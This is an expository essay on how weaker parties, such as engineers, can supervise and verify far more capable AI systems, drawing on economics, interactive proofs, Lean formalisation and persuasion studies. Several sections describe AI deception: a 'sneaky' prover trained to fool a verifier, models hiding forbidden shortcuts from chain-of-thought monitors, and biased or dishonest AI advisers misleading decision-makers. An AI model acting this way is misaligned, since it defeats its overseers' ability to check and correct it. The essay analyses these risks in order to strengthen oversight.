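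The guarantee does not cover some of the cases where the weaker party most needs it. It requires both agents to make the same predictions about the two observations, but a much more capable agent is useful largely because it predicts better. Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible, but the two agents still have to find it.

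A small average error can also include rare but disastrous failures. Suppose the view from the door and the weight on the pedestal each show whether the diamond is there, except that once in 10,000 nights a thief fakes both. Each observation then leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. That is an excellent approximation by the theorem's standard, but the translation could still be wrong every night a thief succeeds.

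### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also try to learn the concepts they lack. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human at chess by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

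Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the chosen continuation with its activity along worse ones. They looked for candidate concepts, each a weighted combination of a few artificial neurons that was consistently more active, or consistently less active, along the chosen continuation.

Most candidate concepts were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers taught the candidates to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the relevant moves. This removed 97.6 per cent of them. The researchers then compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct each remaining concept, and kept the concepts that the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed better. This removed 27.1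 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

Each grandmaster first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the continuations AlphaZero preferred in the same puzzles, with no explanation and no name for the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

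The four grandmasters together solved a quarter of the puzzles before the lesson and just under half afterwards. The first three each had 12 puzzles before and 12 after, and their scores rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth solved 6 of 16 before and 7 of 15 afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, provoked an enemy pawn into attacking it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour matters because the pawn's advance weakens the enemy king, which lets White give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Chess players know each of these ideas separately, but the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles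 for a single concept had in common.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but scores fell on two of the 13 concepts and didn't change on three, and a simple calculation across all 13 gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is still larger than chance would readily explain, but its cause is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the lessons may simply have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. They could rule out a general effect like this when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, because they also trained it on random positions for comparison, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

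The experiment also began with concepts that a machine had already been able to learn, and the people who studied them were among the best chess players alive. It therefore shows that some knowledge can be taught despite a large gap in skill, but not how much of AlphaZero's knowledge could be taught, or whether an average player would have learned anything.

### Reasoning written to be checked

Many AI systems write out their reasoning step by step before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. This text is easier to study than the activity of their neurons, and a weaker party might be able to check it even if that party couldn't have written it.

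Training can make a model's text harder to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution took longer and made more mistakes.

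The researchers then trained a second, much smaller model, the verifier, alongside the first. In each round, the verifier learned to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions. They then trained the larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The new solutions, both correct and incorrect, were added to the verifier's training data for the next round.

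Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge, although the training had used only the small model as a reader. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training, and more of them were correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

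The method worked when the prover's initial training used about 60 to 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's. At 10,000 times, training became unstable and produced weak, unclear solutions, perhaps because the verifier was too limited to check anything. The method also failed when the two models were the same size, and the researchers suspect that the sneaky prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. They could not rule out that better settings would have made the method work in either case.

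The training used problems with known answers, which would be scarce in work beyond human ability. It also produced a model skilled at deception, since a small pilot study suggested that people found the later sneaky solutions harder to catch. And a readable solution need not describe how the model reached its answer. This doesn't matter for a mathematical proof, which a reader can check line by line, but a supervisor who wants to know why a model chose a certain plan needs the reasoning that led to it.

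### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Supervisors already use chains of thought for this purpose. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors that read a model's reasoning caught misbehaviour better than monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, noted a widespread worry that the advantage of reading a model's reasoning could disappear with changes in training or further scaling.

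Training could weaken monitoring if developers penalised a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in 90 of them. Its developers then penalise every mention, and mentions fall to 30. The model may have stopped taking most of the shortcuts, or it may still take all 100 and leave 70 unmentioned. A supervisor who reads only the reasoning can't tell which has happened. The penalty has the same flaw as the labels in the diamond vault, because it rewards text that looks right to the reader.

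Developers can avoid this by never penalising the written reasoning, but that doesn't help if a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down. If larger models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps, the models that most need monitoring will also be able to do the most reasoning without writing it down.

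## When a better-informed speaker has its own aims

A weaker party can understand every word of a report and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the speaker may want to mislead it. Suppose the AI system that planned the electricity grid knows how much reserve capacity the country needs, but would prefer the engineers to build slightly more. It can recommend the larger amount in plain language. How much the engineers can learn from it depends on whether they can check what it says, who chooses the tests, and whether they would notice if it left something out.

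### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard model. Suppose a system advises engineers on how much capacity a country needs. Let ω be that amount, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The system knows ω and sends a message, and the engineers then build an amount a. Their loss is (a − ω)², while the system's is (a − ω − b)², where b is the system's bias and is known to both sides. If b = 0.05, the system always wants 0.05 more than the engineers do.

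Exact figures can't stay believable. If the engineers trusted every number, the system would report 0.55 when the truth was 0.50. If they subtracted 0.05 from each report, the system would add 0.10, and so on without end.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the system reports only whether the need is low, medium or high, and the engineers build to the middle of the range it names. To exaggerate, the system now has to name a higher range, and the engineers may then overshoot what it wants by more than they would have undershot it after an honest report. The system will be honest if the boundaries between the ranges are in the right places.

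At a boundary t, the system must have no preference between the two neighbouring categories. If the lower one has length L and the upper one length M, the engineers will build either t − L/2 or t + M/2. The system's ideal amount, t + b, has to lie halfway between them:

t + b = t + (M − L)/4, so M = L + 4b.

Each category is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.05 the difference is 0.2, so three categories have lengths x, x + 0.2 and x + 0.4. These lengths must add up to 1, so x is about 0.13 and the boundaries are near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth category is impossible because the lengths would add up to more than 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. There are therefore at most three distinct messages, and the engineers build about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

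A larger bias makes exaggeration more tempting, so the categories must be wider to deter it. Seven are possible at b = 0.01 and only two at b = 0.12. From b = 0.25 upwards there is just one, and the engineers learn nothing. These are upper limits, since it is always possible that the system talks nonsense and the engineers ignore it. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist, and repaired it.)

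The vagueness hurts both sides. At b = 0.05, the engineers' average squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if they hear nothing and zero if they hear the whole truth. The vagueness also adds 0.016 to the system's loss. The system would do better if it could commit to honesty, but the model gives it no way to do so.

The speaker's intelligence doesn't appear in these formulas, so a more intelligent system gains no advantage over engineers who know its bias and reason correctly. But if they wrongly believe that b is zero, they will believe its figures and build too much every time. A large gap in capability makes this mistake more likely, because a much more capable system may be better at hiding its bias.

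### AI systems as biased advisers

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave the speaker's role to eight language models. Each model was given the true state, its own bias and the payoffs. The models typically reported the true state plus their bias, rather than a vague category. At a bias of b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A listener who has seen enough earlier reports alongside the true states can work out the bias and subtract it to recover the state.

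The four models that reason before answering could also find the correct categories if the researchers told them how many there should be. They did so in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, but never adopted the strategy unprompted. It would not have helped them, because the listener in the experiment was a statistical procedure that corrected for whatever pattern the messages followed. With such a listener, a speaker does worse by being vague than by exaggerating transparently. The experiment therefore leaves open what these models would do when vagueness benefits the speaker.

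A model could also learn its strategy from rewards. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a simple learning algorithm that tries out messages and gradually favours those that have earned the highest rewards. They proved that the algorithm never settles on a stable strategy if the two sides want different things. In simulations, it usually sent the same message for all high states and came close to revealing the low ones, while constantly drifting towards exaggeration. Both sides did better than in the best outcome of the original model.

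Both results depend on a listener who keeps up with the speaker's strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted their listener to records of the true state, and the listener in Calvano and colleagues' model always knows the algorithm's current strategy. A much weaker listener would probably learn more slowly than the speaker, and it might never find out how much capacity the country had really needed.

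### Steering a judge who makes no mistakes

The engineers could demand tests instead of taking the system's word, with every result published in full. But if the system chooses the tests, it can still influence what they decide. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts.

The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without any evidence she acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor must report whatever the investigation finds, but decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent.

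| | Incriminating result | Clearing result |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |
| Verdict | Convict all 60 | Acquit all 40 |

A defendant with an incriminating result is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty. Nobody has lied to her, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but she can't do better with the evidence she has. Her verdict is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

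The judge's perfect reasoning limits how far the prosecutor can steer her. Her estimates of guilt must average 30 per cent across all 100 defendants, so she can't be at least 50 per cent sure about more than 60 of them. If she convicted only when she was 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions. A weaker party can set a higher standard of proof without understanding the case any better, but it will then also reject more true claims.

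The limit also assumes that the judge knows how the investigation works. If she wrongly believed it was perfect, the prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminates everybody, and she would convict until she noticed that it was finding far too many defendants guilty. An AI system that picks which grid simulations to run is in the prosecutor's position. The engineers may see every result and still not know how often that kind of simulation passes an unsafe design.

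### Evidence the speaker can't fake

The listener does much better if the speaker can stay silent but can't lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose a seller knows the quality of some goods, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and has a certificate that proves it. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 50, so any seller with goods above 50 would show the certificate. Silence would then mean a quality below 50, and buyers would pay a silent seller only 25. Sellers above 25 would now show their certificates too. The same reasoning repeats until every seller with a quality above 0 has a reason to show the certificate. Economists call this unravelling. It works even if buyers have no expertise in the goods, as long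 as they assume the worst about any seller who stays silent.

Unravelling requires that buyers can verify a certificate and that showing one costs little. Buyers must also know which results a seller would want to hide, and that the seller has a certificate. The last condition matters a great deal, because if half of all sellers have no certificate, a seller who shows none may not have one. Buyers then pay about 41 when no certificate is shown, and every seller with proof of a quality below 41 can safely hide it.

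Disclosure is still easy when the capability gap is large, since an AI system can hand over its records with very little effort. But the gap weakens the other conditions. The engineers may be unable to verify a proof that a design is safe. They know to ask for a load test because they know that grids can fail under load, but if the system has discovered a new way for grids to fail, they won't notice that its report leaves this out. The system could also bury the fact in a million pages. And the engineers can't assume the worst without knowing which facts the system would prefer to hide, which depends on its aims. A second AI system with opposing aims would have a reason to point out the omission, if it knew about it.

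A dishonest adviser can badly mislead a decision-maker who can only partly check its claims. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a risky treatment that 40 per cent of patients need. The decision-maker knows this percentage but not which patients need the treatment, and asks an AI system how the need depends on a trait that 60 per cent of patients have. In the worst case, the patients with the trait are exactly the ones who don't need treatment. The system falsely reports that two-thirds of them need it and that nobody else does, which matches the known 40 per cent.

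Two-thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, so the report is consistent with everything the decision-maker can check. A decision-maker who acts on it treats 60 of every 100 patients, none of whom need the treatment, and leaves the other 40 untreated. Without the system, the decision-maker would have treated nobody, because most patients don't need the treatment.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to choose which traits the system sees. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the system sees only a trait that 1 per cent have, it can cause at most that 1 per cent to receive treatment they don't need, because no report consistent with the known 25 per cent rate could make treatment look worthwhile for the other 99 per cent. Restricting the traits also limits how much an honest system can help, so the right choice depends on how likely the decision-maker thinks the system is to be honest.

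### How persuasive AI systems are now

Real listeners fall well short of the judge in the model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a conversation could change people's views. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system.

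The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They picked the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

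The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the systems to the debaters' length and speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The systems then did exactly as well as debaters who had practised for eight hours against the AI that had beaten them.

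This makes it difficult to extrapolate to a much larger gap. The experiment measured the effect of a persuader being able to supply more claims than any person could type, and gave little evidence that the AI systems chose better arguments. A far more capable system might find arguments that no debater would think of, or there may be little left to gain once a persuader is as good as a champion debater. General ability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an earlier experiment with 19 language models in which training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than making it bigger.

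Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth, as language models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far worse at promoting the theories. That protection works only if the model follows the instruction and somebody can tell what is accurate on the subject.

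According to the cheap-talk model, listeners should discount what they hear once they know the speaker's bias. Evidence on whether people do this is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less if they first learned that it intended to. *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, found no detectable difference when participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. It estimated that the warning weakened the effect by 1.8 points, with an uncertainty range from about 6 points weaker to 2.5 points stronger, so the two results may be compatible.

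Persuasion outside a paid experiment appears much harder. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

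Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of strong AI persuasion in the real world. Hackenburg and colleagues found that even a large effect faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they surveyed their participants again five to ten months later.

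These limits are less reassuring when the weaker party is supervising an AI system. A voter can ignore a chatbot, but the engineers have to read the system's report because they asked for it. They may also have to decide only once, and then it doesn't help that their confidence in the plan would fade by the following year. The small effect of covert persuasion is also weak evidence about their situation, because the chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas the engineers and the system talk only about the grid.

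In an experiment closer to this case, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip selected one of two defensible options, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The experts, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

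Both options were defensible, so the experts were not wrong to go along with the agent, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion. But the agent's choices of method largely determined the outcome. The researchers could predict 82 per cent of the experts' recommendations on whether to expand the policy or end it using only the coin flips on the four decisions, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Like the prosecutor, the agent influenced the conclusion by choosing what to examine, and most of the experts believed they had reached it themselves.

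## Checking answers without understanding how they were found

The engineers can rely less on the AI system's honesty if they can test its claims directly. A person can check a completed sudoku without knowing how it was solved, and the result is the same whether the solution came from an honest adviser, a hostile one or a lucky guess. Few claims are this easy to test, but a weak verifier can check many others that seem far too hard for it.

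### Testing a product of two matrices

Engineering software often multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product AB of two matrices A and B combines a row of A with a column of B, so the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for tables with n rows and n columns. Suppose the AI system supplies a table C and claims that it equals AB. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check this without multiplying A by B.

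The engineers toss a coin n times to get a random column r of 0s and 1s. They multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the product with C times r. If C is AB, the two are equal. Multiplying a table by a column takes only n² multiplications, so one pass of the test takes about 3n².

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer, C, has (43, 51) as its second row. If r is (0, 1), then Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the engineers find the error. If r is (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), and they miss it.

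One pass detects an error at least half the time. If an entry in C is wrong, changing the coin toss for its column from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, shifts the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the difference can't be zero both times. The probability that twenty passes with fresh tosses all miss the error is at most 1/2^20, less than one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the twenty passes take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the ordinary method.

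These odds depend only on the coin tosses, so a more capable system can't improve its chances. But the system has to hand over C before the engineers toss the coins. Otherwise, if r were (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass.

### Questioning a prover about an enormous sum

Freivalds' test needs the whole answer in writing, but an interactive proof, like the ones Bob used to find an interpreter for Alice, doesn't. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced one of the most important examples, the sum-check protocol, around 1990. The prover claims a value for the sum of a formula over every combination of 0s and 1s, and the verifier checks it without adding up the terms.

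Take the formula g(x, y) = x + 2xy over the integers modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Its values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 0, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 3, so the true sum is 4. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 4. It adds up g over y alone, leaving x open, and sends the resulting formula, 4X.
2. The verifier puts 0 and 1 into 4X. The results, 0 and 4, add up to the claimed 4. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, which turns 4X into 28. The prover now has to show that g(7, 0) and g(7, 1) add up to 28.
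3. The prover sends the formula for g(7, X), which is 7 + 14X. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 7 and 21, which add up to 28.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, which turns 7 + 14X into 77. It calculates g(7, 5) for itself, also gets 77, and accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 5. Sending 4X would fail the check in step 2, so it has to send a different formula, such as 5X. The verifier accepts only formulas of the form a + bX, and two different formulas of this form agree at no more than one of the 101 numbers. 4X and 5X agree only at 0. Unless the verifier picks 0, the prover has to defend another false claim. If the verifier picks 7, for example, the prover has to show that the two remaining terms add up to 35 when they really add up to 28.

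The prover might then send 7 + 21X, which passes the check in step 3 because 7 and 28 add up to 35. This formula again agrees with the true one, 7 + 14X, at only one number. At 5 the prover's formula gives 112, or 11 modulo 101, while the verifier calculates 77 and rejects the claim. The prover has at most a 1/101 chance of escaping detection in each round, so the verifier accepts a false sum with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

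The verifier saves no work with only two variables. With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10^30 terms, but the verifier would read only 100 short formulas and calculate g once. A cheating prover would also get 100 chances to escape detection, so the verifier would replace 101 with a much larger prime. A 20-digit prime brings the risk of accepting a false answer below one in a million billion.

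Lund and his colleagues used sums like this to count the ways of making a logical statement true, with multiplication for "and" and 1 − x for "not x". Adi Shamir soon extended their method to every problem in PSPACE, including deciding who can force a win in Hex. Interactive proofs with a single prover cannot cover problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that limits Bob.

Such proofs therefore cover exactly the problems in PSPACE, however powerful the prover is. Extra capability doesn't help a prover pass off a false claim, but the prover may need a great deal of capability to prove a true one. To prove a claim about a large Hex board, for instance, it must be able to work out perfect play. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues addressed this problem with a protocol that keeps the prover's work within practical limits for ordinary computations that split into many parallel parts.

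The greater difficulty for the engineers is that the verifier must start with an exact formula. They can use these methods to check a load calculation, but "the plan is safe" is not yet a claim about such a formula.

### Proofs written for a computer

Mathematicians can state and prove a much wider range of claims in a formal language, such as the programming language Lean, where every step follows from fixed rules. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step, so people can rely on the result without reading the proof, even if its author is far more capable than they are.

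Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that Claude followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument. Buzzard had been leading a human effort to formalise a more modern proof.

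Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the result. As he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), his own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to say anything about the proof until he had seen Lean accept it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check succeeded on that machine.

Anyone who relies on such a check is trusting the kernel, and Buzzard mentions that Lean's has had a soundness bug. Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry" or add new axioms. A careful verifier looks for both and can run the proof through a second, independently written checker. These precautions require no understanding of the mathematics, so they work as well against a very capable author as against a careless one.

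A successful check shows that the proof is valid, but not whether the formal statement matches what people meant or whether anyone understands why the statement is true.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement and the failure would draw attention to the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the two lines had covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case that Fermat settled himself, a short proof would have passed every check.

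On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open mathematical problems. It withdrew three within a day because of errors (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. Many of the others did, but nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the original problems when Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

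Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a narrower corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

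Comparing the two statements is harder when the subject is difficult. OpenAI also announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts agreed to examine it. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the ones physicists and mathematicians normally use (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). By the end of the month, they had found the formal theorem OpenAI first offered "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

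Computers validated the proof, but the committee needed leading specialists to judge the statement. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, but nobody has yet vetted its statement in this way. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

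A successful proof is reasonable evidence against accidental errors in the definitions, because a random error would probably make the theorem false. But a prover trying to mislead would choose an error that keeps the theorem provable, so the proof is only weak evidence against deliberate errors.

The written version of a proof can also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with the formal version in Lean, and finds that the two arguments don't correspond. The formal proof can still be valid, but people who study the written one to learn why the theorem holds are studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

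Bastounis and colleagues also proved that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no single method can work on every text. Experts can still check a particular statement, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

### Theorems that few people understand

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what a valid proof of the right statement can leave unexplained. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which n variables must each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition involves up to three variables. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, while trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, no method could do fundamentally better, because the exponent would always grow in proportion to n.

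In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, both with proofs checked in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input. Hexagon, the site that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

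In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper. He also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far too many for any computer to store. OpenAI's paper doesn't mention this. The theorem is true, but the algorithm wouldn't help a company speed up its scheduling. Checking the proof in Lean could not reveal this problem, because the theorem doesn't guarantee a speedup for puzzles of practical size.

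People caught up quickly in this case. Fortnow, one of the inventors of sum-check, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Their knowledge of the field helped, as did knowing which answer to look for. Other results may take far longer to understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called this a moment of enormous historic significance, but it expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. The institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and the principles behind its rules cover both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

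Academic institutions have started to test separately whether authors understand their work. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public and carry their names. A video is a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote.

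Understanding would be harder to fake under live questioning. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose such questioning for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it without letting them consult an AI system. If nobody on the team could explain a key part, development of that work would stop until someone could.

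Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. This claim is too strong for a theorem, because anyone who has read the statement can rely on a checked proof of it. It is more convincing for a training method or a power grid, where nobody has written down everything the design must do. Engineers who understand the design may notice when it meets the stated requirements in a way nobody wanted.

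The audits are meant mainly for work that people could understand but no longer have time to read. They wouldn't require anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. If people couldn't understand a design at all, the auditors could stop it but couldn't help anyone approve it.

### Demanding a proof of safe behaviour

A government could refuse to run an AI system, or carry out its plans, without a formal proof that the result would be safe. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They proposed having powerful AI find the proofs, which would take people far too long, and having simple, trusted programs check them. Hardware could then be built to run only code that comes with a valid proof. Since it is hard to prove anything about a large neural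 network, they hoped AI could also extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, sets out the three parts such a guarantee needs. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification within the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

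The results of 2026 support the part of this programme that once looked least realistic. AI systems can now write proofs millions of lines long, and ordinary software can check them. But even in mathematics, where every term has an exact definition, experts had to correct the formal statement of the Yang–Mills theorem. Physical systems and human values are much harder to define.

A proof about the physical world can fail when the world doesn't match its assumptions. Proofs about software normally assume, for example, that a memory chip keeps whatever the computer stores in it. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could alter data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby rows of the chip. A proof that the software protected the data would still have been valid, but it wouldn't have applied to that chip, because the chip didn't store data as the proof assumed.

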